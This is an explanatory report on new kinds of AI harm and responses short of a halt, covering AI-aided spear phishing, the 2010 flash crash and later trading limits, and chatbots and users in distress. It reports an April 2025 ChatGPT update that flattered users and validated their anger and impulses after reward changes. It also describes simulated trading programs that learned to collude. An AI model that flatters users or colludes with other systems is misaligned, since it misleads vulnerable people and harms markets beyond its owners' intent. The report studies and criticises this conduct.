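# Whether future AI could cause new kinds of harm, and what can be done without halting its development

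## What counts as a new kind of harm, and which responses stop short of a halt

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems for tasks that otherwise require human intelligence, such as using language, recognising images or planning. Its best-known products are general-purpose models, which developers train on huge quantities of text, images and code. People use these models for almost any purpose, from drafting letters to finding flaws in software, and the models are already involved in ordinary harms such as fraud. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about whether future AI could cause serious new kinds of harm, and whether anything short of halting its development could prevent that harm.

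### What can be new about a harm

A harm can be new because nobody has seen that type of event before. The internet brought the worm, a malicious program that copies itself from machine to machine. In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan write that worms caused billions of dollars of damage.

A familiar harm can also come from a new kind of actor. Kapoor and Narayanan note that in the early years of the web, fifteen-year-olds were able to bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. With AI, the new actor might be a small terrorist group that knocks out a power grid, as state-level attackers have already done in Ukrainian cities. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues work through that example in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). The new actor might also be the AI system itself, if it does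 damage that no user intended.

Another category is harm that is familiar in both respects but grows so much in scale or speed, or becomes so cheap to cause, that existing defences stop working. A large jump in ability does not always defeat those defences. For example, security researchers have long had automated tools that find software flaws at a scale no human can match, such as fuzzers, which bombard a program with odd inputs until it breaks. Attackers could download these tools too, but defenders ran them on their own systems, to which they had deeper access, and the tools became a standard part of defence. Kapoor and Narayanan take this as a sign that society can absorb large gains in attacking power, though they concede that the age of computer worms was neither smooth nor painless and that attackers had the upper hand for a while.

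Harm from AI, whether new or not, is direct when an AI system or a person using one harms a victim, and indirect when it comes through changes that AI causes in markets, institutions or habits, with no single damaging act. Faked images and recordings can cause both kinds. In *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Jamie Bernardi gives an example of direct harm: high-school students have used freely available AI systems to make deepfakes, realistic fake pictures or videos, that humiliate women and girls. The harm is indirect if most people come to believe that they can no longer tell a fake recording from a real one, because a politician incriminated by a genuine recording can then dismiss it as fake. Scholars call this benefit the "liar's dividend". It doesn't require anyone to fake a recording, and nobody in particular is to blame for it. Bernardi and colleagues point out that AI's part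 in harm is often much more diffuse and indirect than that of tobacco or carbon emissions, which makes the harm harder to detect.

### From the model to the damage

Bernardi and colleagues trace harm along five links. First, someone develops a capability, something a model can do when a person sets it to the task. The capability then spreads to users, a step the authors call diffusion. Someone uses it in a way that could do damage, on purpose or by accident. That use leads to a first harmful event, which has wider effects that might be counted in lives, money or national security.

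A response can act just before any of these links. The authors use "capability-modifying" for measures that shape which capabilities exist or who gets them, and "adaptation" for all responses further down the chain. Adaptation reduces the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of spread, without limiting the capability itself. They divide it into three types: avoidance, which makes harmful use harder or costlier; defence, which lowers the chance that a harmful use succeeds; and remedy, which limits the consequences if it does. Climate policy has the same split, between cutting emissions and building flood walls.

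In spear phishing, a criminal emails a particular person, using details of that person's work or colleagues, to get a password or confidential files. The AI capability involved is writing fluent, persuasive, personal messages. A developer can train a model to refuse requests for scams, but Narayanan and Kapoor explain in *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025) why this protects so little. An attack consists of tasks that look innocent one at a time, such as reading public profiles, picking people to approach and drafting a friendly email, and only the attacker's own software joins them. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or fraud.

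At the next link, diffusion, the developer can offer the model only through its own servers, watch for abuse and close abusers' accounts. This works only while nobody else supplies an equivalent model, and equivalents get cheaper. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing for GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later another company, Mosaic, claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. If anyone publishes an open-weight model, whose parameters people can download and run themselves, no developer can recall it.

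The next stage is use. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* reports a 2024 trial on 101 recruited volunteers in which a tool searched the web for facts about each person and found accurate and useful information in 88% of cases. Avoidance would therefore mean making staff names and contact details harder to harvest, or prosecuting spear phishing visibly enough to deter people from trying it.

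The same trial compared how often people clicked the link in each email. The rate was 12% for generic scam messages from online databases, 54% for messages written by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI messages, and 56% for AI messages with some human help. With so few participants, the difference between 54% and 56% is noise, but the gap between 12% and 54% is hard to attribute to chance. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) cites a larger study with a similar result. In that study of 9,000 people at a large university, AI-written emails that seemed to come from inside the organisation did as well as those written by communications professionals.

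Still, the first harmful event in Bernardi and colleagues' example comes after the click, when the criminal gains access to the sensitive files. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* also observes that security software that checks links and blocks automatic downloads often stands between the click and the files. Click rates measure how persuasive the email is, not how well these defences work.

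*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), a newer user study, offers some evidence on which defences those should be. Its participants rated 35 AI-written emails, and the more personal an email seemed, the less suspicious they tended to find it (a rank correlation of −0.49, where −1 would mean a perfect inverse relation). This is a problem for staff training, because AI can now add personal detail at almost no cost. Spam filters, tight limits on who can open sensitive files and a rule that a colleague must approve access do not depend on anyone being suspicious.

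Suppose the criminal gets in anyway, copies documents from an arms manufacturer and sells them to a foreign state, which uses them to build a weapon or to find its weaknesses. Once the harm has had this wider impact, only remedy remains. The company could have planted false documents among the real ones, so that the buyer can't trust any of them. For ordinary victims of financial scams, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* suggests insurance or compensation.

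Spear phishing is an old crime, and the same kinds of criminals commit it with AI. AI reduces the expert time needed to write an expert-quality message to each victim. That would make the harm new in kind only if the resulting volume of good forgeries got past filters and access controls that worked before, and none of these trials measured that.

### How drastic a response is

The chain also orders the possible responses from most to least drastic. The most drastic is to halt development, so that the capability never exists. The other three stop short of a halt. A developer or government can limit the model's release. The developer can change how the model behaves, for example by training it to refuse certain requests. Or other people can leave the model alone and change the world around it.

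Some responses that stop short of a halt still restrict people. Under staged release, a developer makes a model available to a small group and widens access step by step. Development continues, and Bernardi and colleagues recommend the practice because it gives society time to adapt, but people outside the first group have to wait, whatever they want the model for. Refusals are also restrictive. A model that will not discuss virology hinders a would-be bioterrorist, but also a student or a scientist working on a treatment. Only measures such as patching software, screening orders for synthetic DNA or reporting incidents leave both release and lawful use unrestricted, so we can call them non-restrictive measures. They still cost money, and the schools, hospitals and small public bodies that most need patching can seldom afford it.

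For government action, Kapoor and Narayanan offer a more exact test of what makes an intervention "extraordinary". They name three marks:

- It is precautionary. It restricts an activity because of harm that people anticipate, before anyone has demonstrated the harm, and it is more extraordinary still if a less restrictive alternative exists.
- It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm. A ban on releasing a model falls on the company that built it and on its honest users, because of what a few criminals might do.
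- It bypasses the normal processes of government, through emergency declarations or executive orders, for instance.

An intervention need not have all three marks, and each can be present to a greater or lesser degree, but the more there are, the stronger the justification must be. The authors put voluntary testing of models before release fairly low on this spectrum, and they call American export controls on advanced chips modest. Licences for releasing models, or a ban on open-weight ones, would sit much higher. The test also distinguishes between cases of staged release that otherwise look alike. A company's decision to delay its own model involves no government action. If a government ordered the same delay because of a forecast, the order would have all three marks, even though the public would have access to the same models in either case.

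Kapoor and Narayanan devised the test for use in an argument, and it reflects their priorities by requiring justification for restrictions on liberty. Someone who thinks a single failure could kill millions would also ask how bad things could get if the government waits for demonstrated harm, which the three criteria don't address.

### Who holds what

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is a normal technology. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the term allows for large effects. In their view, people can remain in control of AI as a tool, and its economic effects will take decades, as products appear and organisations rebuild themselves around them. Factories had electric power for nearly forty years before it showed up in productivity statistics. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophe from an AI system that works against its users' intentions a "speculative" risk,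 meaning that the true risk may turn out to be zero and that research could settle the matter. Their confidence about criminals and terrorists needs a separate argument, because attackers don't have to wait for organisations to change their habits. They say this risk depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability, and that policy can shift the balance.

The American writer Derek Thompson accepts much of this. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) grants that growth and employment so far look as the normal view predicts, then asks what would follow if the view were wrong. He worries about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models write the code for better models, which then do the same. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has estimated a 60% chance of reaching that threshold by 2028. Thompson remarks that cars changed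 the world but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". Kapoor and Narayanan read him as concluding that AI is abnormal because its dangers can surprise even its developers, and that this justifies keeping some products off the market. They complain, fairly, that he does not specify the restrictions. The two camps still disagree about whether to restrict release or build up society's defences.

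Other people expect serious harm without any leap in ability. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are again among them, argue that if AI is a normal technology, job losses in particular occupations, inequality, mass surveillance, the concentration of power and the erosion of trust matter more than the catastrophes, because these harms come from people and organisations pursuing their own interests with the tools they already have. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such harms could end humanity, but some scholars think they could if they accumulate.

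Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that only a halt would be enough. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that developers train AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, so nobody can choose what a system far cleverer than its makers would pursue, and that humanity would not survive a failure and so could not try again. In their view, the measures in the previous paragraphs would address lesser problems but not the fatal one.

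These people seldom disagree about the facts of today's AI. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract arguments about AI risk from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, which has hosted many leading figures in the field. The interviews contained 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about extinction, and the two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and causal claims. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, agree about the current state of the technology and that extinction is unacceptable, but disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects countermeasures to emerge, as they have after earlier breakthroughs. Yampolskiy replies that lasting control of a superhuman system would take something like the most complex software ever written, free of bugs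 for a century or more, with no second chance. One podcast is a narrow sample, and the reasons guests give in public may differ from their actual reasons. But the disagreement about recovery explains why the dispute over a halt is so hard to resolve. Remedies, and most of what societies learn from accidents, depend on enough of society surviving the first harmful event to act on it. Anyone who doubts that this would hold for some class of AI failure will consider the lower end of the chain useless against it, even if it works well against phishing.

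### How likely experts think it is

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a project of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and partners, reports the largest recent survey to quantify these fears. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks, experts who claimed relevant knowledge divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale intangible harm, such as the collapse of democratic norms.

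The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under "business as usual", in which governments and companies keep up their present practices but add no new measures against AI risks. They put the chance at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities in AI systems (95% confidence interval 16.9 to 26.4), 21% for AI-aided weapons and cyberattacks, and 18% for the centralisation of power. They also rated a scenario in which governments and companies make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts, which is about as close as the survey comes to measures short of a halt. In that scenario, the figures for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks fell to 12%, only five risks stayed above 10%, and none fell below 5%. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the findings, adds that most established systems of risk governance would consider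 a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years intolerable.

The participants who gave these estimates know AI risks but have no track record as forecasters, and studies of long-range forecasting have found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than proven forecasters do. Some participants nominated themselves, and 163 of the 826 invitees the team could track took part, so worried people may well be over-represented. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. The 10% threshold is a convenience, as the authors say. The estimates for the 18 risks cannot be added up, because the risks overlap, one catastrophe could set off another, and nobody asked participants for the chance that at least one would happen.

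The definition of catastrophe is a bigger problem than any of this. A million deaths and $100 billion in losses are hardly equivalent. The team first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some of the risks already do more damage than that every year. If raters added up losses over the whole period, a risk of a familiar kind that costs $20 billion a year would reach $100 billion by 2030. Forecasting tournaments with much stricter definitions, in one case 800 million deaths, have produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for the same date. The survey is therefore decent evidence that many informed people expect AI to do a great deal of harm soon, but we can learn little from it about whether that harm will be of a new kind.

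Saeri and colleagues did not ask experts which responses work. They described the "pragmatic" scenario in one sentence, so each expert had to imagine the policies behind it. The fall from 21% to 12% therefore reflects the experts' hopes for unspecified measures and offers little evidence about which responses work.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment that more than 100 experts helped guide, calls current efforts to build resilience "uneven and largely untested". It defines resilience as a society's ability to resist a shock, absorb what gets through, recover, and adapt so that the next one does less damage. Against a cyberattack, for instance, a second login step helps an organisation resist, dividing its network into compartments helps it absorb the damage, offline backups help it recover, and incident reports help others adapt. Plans for responding to cyber incidents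 are fairly mature, but software that detects AI-made content is still at an early stage, and there is little evidence that most measures work against AI in particular. Attackers can also use the tools that help defenders find software flaws.

Limited funding is one reason evidence is lacking. The UK's AI Security Institute has awarded grants of up to £4 million in total for projects that safeguard societal systems. By comparison, private investment in generative AI alone was $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to a group of causes that includes technical work on resilience, but the pledge does not show how much will go to that work. In August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) said that resilience is necessary where prevention is difficult, and that its main challenge is preparing for incidents nobody has yet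 imagined.

With forecasts this loose and tests this few, particular cases have to carry much of the argument, and a case can do so only if it answers four questions:

1. What was the harm, was it direct or indirect, and what if anything was new about it?
2. Did it take a capability that earlier systems lacked? (The answer can change with the baseline one compares against, and researchers dispute the baselines.)
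3. What did people do about it without halting development?
4. What evidence shows that this worked?

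## The 2010 flash crash and the trading limits that followed

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered in about half an hour, in what traders call the flash crash. According to early figures from SEC and CFTC (2010), the two federal market regulators, the S&P 500 index of large companies was 4.35% below the previous day's close at 2:40 p.m. in New York. A few minutes later it was down 8.58%, and by 3:00 p.m. the loss had narrowed to 4.90%. Crashes are an old kind of harm, but this one was over before most people could react. It also arose indirectly, from many firms' programs reacting to one another.

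### Half an hour on 6 May

Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, published the official account that autumn, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. It begins with the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500. Investors who own many shares often sell E-minis to offset their losses if share prices fall.

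At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program designed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms that use computers to trade within fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long. Other firms bought E-minis and immediately sold the matching shares, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market.

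The high-frequency traders soon began trading the contracts among themselves. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The fund's program counted these trades as market volume, so 10,000 contracts traded in one minute meant selling 900 in the next, and 40,000 meant selling 3,600, even if no new buyers had arrived.

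By 2:45:28 the buy orders waiting in the E-mini market covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. With so few buy orders left, the price fell 12.75 points, more than 1%, in roughly half a second on sales of 1,100 contracts, according to Senate testimony by Terrence Duffy (2010), chairman of the company that runs the exchange. The contracts sold were worth less than $60 million.

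An automatic safeguard on the exchange then stopped trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter and cancel orders during the pause, and an auction set the price at which trading resumed. The E-mini rose by more than 40 points in the next three minutes. The fund's program had sold only about 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause, and it sold the rest while prices were recovering. Selling was heavy during both the fall and the rebound, but prices recovered because buyers had returned.

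Individual shares had no such safeguard. Many firms had set their systems to stop trading when prices moved abnormally, so that staff could check what was happening. Once those firms stopped, some sell orders were filled at "stub quotes", bids of as little as a cent that dealers posted to meet a duty to quote a price and never expected anyone to accept. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., investors made over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Many of the orders came from ordinary savers, some of whom had left instructions to sell if a share fell to a certain price.

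That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel trades at prices at least 60% away from the last price at or before 2:40 p.m., according to SEC staff. This reversed the most extreme losses, but a saver who had sold at a 59% discount got nothing back.

### The dispute over the cause

Hardly anyone disputes that buyers vanished, but people disagree about why and about how much blame the fund deserves. *CME Questions SEC-CFTC Flash Crash Conclusions* (2010) reproduces a statement in which the exchange's owner defended the fund's sales as genuine hedging and denied that the E-mini had caused the day's events. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund never submitted orders that would trade immediately against waiting bids. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who studied the fund's own trades, found that about half of its sell orders did.

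Menkveld and Yueshen give a different explanation in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*. The same or closely linked securities trade on many exchanges, and arbitrageurs normally keep prices in line by buying where a security is cheap and selling where it is expensive. If they stop, a seller can reach only the buyers on one exchange. Menkveld and Yueshen wrote in INSEAD Knowledge that prices had drifted apart between exchanges just before the crash, and that the stocks where this happened first were the first to crash. They call their evidence suggestive, which seems right, since whatever drove away the arbitrageurs might also have driven away everyone else.

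A third account appeared in 2015, when American authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader working from his parents' home in west London, with "spoofing", which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, to mislead other traders about supply or demand. Sarao's program kept four to six very large sell orders a few price steps above the best offer and moved them whenever the market moved. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), the program changed its orders more than 81,000 times on 6 May and sold 81 contracts. The orders made up 20 to 29% of the sell side of the E-mini market. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, and admitted contributing to the imbalance between sellers and buyers that day.

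The original investigators had missed all of this. They had every order from the exchange but did not look for spoofing, according to James Moser, the CFTC's acting chief economist at the time of the crash (Treasury & Risk, 2015). Still, Sarao is unlikely to have caused the crash on his own. He cancelled the layered orders at 2:40 New York time, before the steepest part of the fall. He also admitted to successful manipulation on at least 12 days, only one of which is known for a crash. His guilty plea shows that he broke the law, but it does not show how far prices would have fallen without him.

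### Why it took no unusual ability

*The Flash Crash* (2017), by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, provides the best evidence on the high-frequency traders. It uses records of every E-mini trade, with account numbers, for 6 May and the three days before it, and compares second-by-second changes in traders' holdings with changes in price. The relation between the two was the same during the crash as on the earlier days for high-frequency traders, but it changed for slower dealers. Together, the two groups never held more than a net 6,000 contracts, while the fund wanted to sell 75,000.

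On 6 May, the fastest programs in the market did what they had done harmlessly all week. In an earlier draft, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash, but that their response to the selling made prices more volatile. Their habit of getting rid of contracts within seconds becomes dangerous when no slower trader is willing to hold them.

The fund's program was cruder still. In the preceding year, the same fund had carried out another very large sale using people and software that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. On 6 May the whole sale took about 20 minutes. A more capable program that took account of price would probably have done less damage. This case suggests that automation can cause serious harm before it becomes very clever.

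The crash did not trigger the existing rule for halting the whole stock market. The rule required a fall of at least 10% in the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies, and the index fell by at most 9.16% that day.

### From circuit breakers to price bands

Regulators allowed automated trading to continue and did little to slow it down. In June 2010 the SEC approved a trial of "circuit breakers" for single stocks, at first only those in the S&P 500. If a share's price moved 10% within five minutes, trading in it stopped for five minutes. But the breaker responded to trades that had already happened, so a single mistaken sale at an unrealistic price could set it off.

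On 31 May 2012 the SEC approved a replacement called limit up-limit down, which it describes in *New Measures to Address Market Volatility*. The new rule prevents bad trades instead of reacting to them. Exchanges began to phase it in during 2013.

Suppose a large company's shares have traded at an average of $40 over the past five minutes. For most large companies the band is 5% either side of that average, so nobody may trade below $38 or above $42. An investor tries to sell a huge block. There are bids at $39.80, $39.50 and $38.40, and below them only a stub quote at one cent. In 2010 the last shares could have sold for a cent. With the band, the sale stops after the bid at $38.40, and any remaining shares can be offered at no less than $38. If buyers don't take all of that offer within 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes on every exchange, and then the exchange that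 lists it holds an auction to restart trading.

The band also moves with the five-minute average. If that average drops to $39, the lower limit falls to $37.05. The rule therefore limits how fast a price can fall but not how far, which is sensible when bad news has made the company worth less.

### 24 August 2015

The first severe test of these limits came on a Monday morning in August 2015, after worries about China's economy drove down markets around the world. Before the stock market opened, the most heavily traded S&P 500 fund was down more than 5% and E-mini futures had reached their own 5% limit, according to SEC staff in *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). The price bands then halted trading 1,278 times. The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* counted 327 exchange-traded products among the securities affected. These are mostly exchange-traded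 funds, which hold a basket of assets and trade like a share. One estimate, reported in Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*, attributed about 85% of the day's halts, or more than 1,000, to such funds, so many of them must have been halted more than once.

Part of the trouble came from how the price bands were calculated. Each band needs a starting price, normally the one from the opening auction. If nobody traded in the auction, the rule used the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer. For example, a fund worth $45 might have had only a $20 bid and a $50 offer at the open, which gives a midpoint of $35. The bands were twice as wide around the open, so the fund could trade between $31.50 and $38.50, and a buyer willing to pay $45 would have set off a halt.

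The halts also hindered the arbitrageurs who might have corrected prices. Arbitrageurs keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings by trading one against the other, which they can't do safely if trading in either may be halted at any moment. Some funds sold that morning at steep discounts to the value of their holdings. If Menkveld and Yueshen are right about 2010, the halts had brought back a version of the problem they were meant to prevent.

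From 18 July 2016, the exchanges based the starting price of a security with no opening trade on the previous day's close instead of the midpoint. They had shown that the midpoint was often skewed and that most of the halts had hit securities with no opening trade, according to a later SEC document. They also worked on common reopening procedures, because differences in when and how they responded had made that morning worse (Compliance Week, *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts*, 2016).

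The remedy took about six years and at least two major revisions, and regulators found its worst fault only during a real panic. They could learn this way because the failures were survivable. Prices recovered, exchanges could cancel trades, and regulators could work out from the records what had gone wrong.

### Whether halts calm a market

Regulators had also tightened the halt for the whole market. Trading now stops for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous close. A 13% fall brings a second halt, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. The 7% rule stopped trading four times in March 2020, on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. The index closed more than 7% down on three of those days, including a fall of nearly 12% on the 16th.

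That doesn't show the halts failed, since investors had good reason to think companies were worth less. A working group the exchanges set up concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed trading. But the exchanges were judging their own rule, and nobody can observe how trading would have gone on those days without it.

The standard objection to trading limits is that they can cause the selling they are supposed to prevent. Traders who fear being locked into a position rush to sell before trading stops, which economists call the magnet effect. Critics most often cite China in January 2016, when a new rule halted the market for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed it for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January the market reached both limits in less than half an hour of trading, and the authorities suspended the rule, which had been in force for only four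 trading days. Because the two limits were so close together, anyone still holding shares after the first halt had a strong reason to sell before the second.

The evidence against limits on single stocks is weaker. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports that earlier studies conflict, but found that trading in Chinese shares tended to calm as prices neared their limits. On the Tehran exchange, however, researchers looking for a magnet effect found that institutions contributed more to it than other investors did. An older comparison in *Critical Market Crashes* notes that France, Switzerland and Israel had strict circuit breakers in the crash of 1987 and still suffered some of the largest cumulative losses, but countries differ in too many ways for this to prove much.

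Simulation avoids that difficulty but is less realistic. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) describes an artificial market whose simulated traders sell automatically once their losses reach a certain size. Price limits and circuit breakers prevented falls about equally well when they had the same price range and time window. The settings therefore matter more than the choice between the two, and the events of August 2015 and January 2016 support the same conclusion. Halts work well against mistaken orders and a sudden shortage of buyers, but much less well when people have lasting reasons to sell.

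### Trading systems that learn

The trading programs of 2010 followed rules that people had written, but regulators now also worry about systems that learn their own strategies. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms relying on similar AI models could take similar positions and then all sell at once under stress, making a shock worse. It also warned that a model might learn that turmoil is profitable and act to cause it, or that models might collude without any manager intending it or noticing. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, reported in October 2025 that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring how financial firms use AI. Neither body claimed that AI had already caused a crash.

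In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated markets in which several trading programs learned by trial and error. The programs could not communicate and were not told to cooperate, but they still learned to trade less aggressively on what they knew, which gave all of them higher profits than competition would have allowed. In some markets they sustained this collusion by responding to suspicious price movements with a spell of aggressive trading as punishment. In others they colluded because they shared a flaw in learning and gave up aggressive trading too soon after losing money on it. Real markets have many more competitors, so the result shows that such collusion is possible but not how common it would be.

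Existing limits would stop some of this. A price band works the same way whether the sellers are people, simple programs or learning systems, so it would stop a sell-off that left the market without buyers in seconds. It would miss a slower one. If a share fell by 1% a minute with trading spread evenly, the five-minute average would fall too, staying roughly 2.5 to 4% above the current price. The share could lose a quarter of its value in half an hour without touching a 5% band. If the whole market fell like that, the 7% halt would stop it, but a halt helps only if new buyers turn up during the pause, and they may not if most firms are consulting similar models.

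Trading limits would not stop collusion, because it needs no sudden movement in price. American law is not much better suited to trading programs, because it defines spoofing by the intention to cancel orders, which prosecutors had to show in the case against Sarao. If a program discovers a profitable pattern that its owner never asked for and doesn't understand, prosecutors may find no intention to prove. Regulators would have to look for the pattern itself in the trading records. In 2010 they had the complete records of Sarao's orders but didn't think to look for a pattern in them.

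## Chatbots and users in mental distress

A chatbot, a program that converses in ordinary language, can hurt a person directly by encouraging a delusion or a plan for suicide. In the flash crash, investors were hurt by the combined effect of many firms' programs. Even a chatbot without the dangerous expertise needed to design a virus or break into a bank can tell a frightened person that the fear is justified.

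Delusions have often drawn on the technology of the day. The commentary *AI psychosis is not a new threat* points out that patients have attributed secret messages to radio, television and the internet. It says that what is new about chatbots is their fluent replies, which can seem personal or authoritative. People can also pass delusions to one another, in a rare disorder called *folie à deux*, but one person can influence only a limited number of others. If chatbots cause a new kind of harm, it is because of their scale. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, so a small change in how it responds reaches all of them at once.

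### The flattering update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it pleased users at the expense of honesty or good sense. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

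The fault arose in a late stage of training. In this stage the model writes answers, each answer receives scores called reward signals, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. OpenAI combines many such signals, for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update it added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. In its first account, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

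Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It could not have recalled an open-weight model in this way.

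In the update, OpenAI changed what it rewarded GPT-4o for and added no new ability that could explain the danger. The company promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good. It also admitted that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that it had not made this use a primary focus.

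### How many users show signs of distress

Six months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated the shares of users who show signs of distress in a given week. The shares are small, but they amount to a great many people. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had said that same month that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*.

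| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis (loss of contact with reality) or mania (abnormally high mood and energy) | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs, so they can't be added to get a total. The figures also depend on software that looks for something rare, which makes errors hard to avoid. If 1,500 of a million users were planning suicide, a detector that caught 90% of them but wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 1,350 people correctly and 9,985 wrongly, so nearly nine in ten alarms would be false. These error rates are invented, but OpenAI acknowledges the same trade-off and warns that its estimates may change materially.

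Even perfect counts would not show that ChatGPT caused the distress. A far higher share of callers to a crisis line are suicidal, because suicidal people seek it out. People also bring their troubles to a chatbot because it is free, private and available at any hour. To learn whether it makes them worse, researchers need to compare them with similar people who use it less or differently, preferably by randomly assigning how people use it.

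### What the trials found

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week trial of ChatGPT with 981 people, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. The researchers came from MIT and from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Participants talked to the chatbot for at least five minutes a day, by text or in one of two voices, about personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. On average, they ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

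The differences between the assigned groups were tiny. People assigned to discuss personal topics finished 0.03 points lonelier, on a scale from 1 to 4, than people who chose their own topics, and were slightly less dependent on the chatbot. Heavier users were lonelier, socialised less and depended more on ChatGPT, and this finding attracted the most concern. But participants chose how long to talk. The analysis adjusted for how lonely they were at the start, but not for events during the study, such as a divorce or a lost job, that could make someone both lonelier and more talkative.

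A smaller trial did include people who used no chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day either chatting with Replika, a chatbot sold as a companion, or playing word games. After 21 days, the researchers found no significant overall effect on social health or relationships.

The most informative trial, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), varied the chatbot's warmth. The researchers, from the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, found a direction in a model's internal calculations that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user by joking, claiming to have feelings and sharing personal details. They added or subtracted different amounts of it to make five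 versions of the model, from very cold to very warm. Then 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

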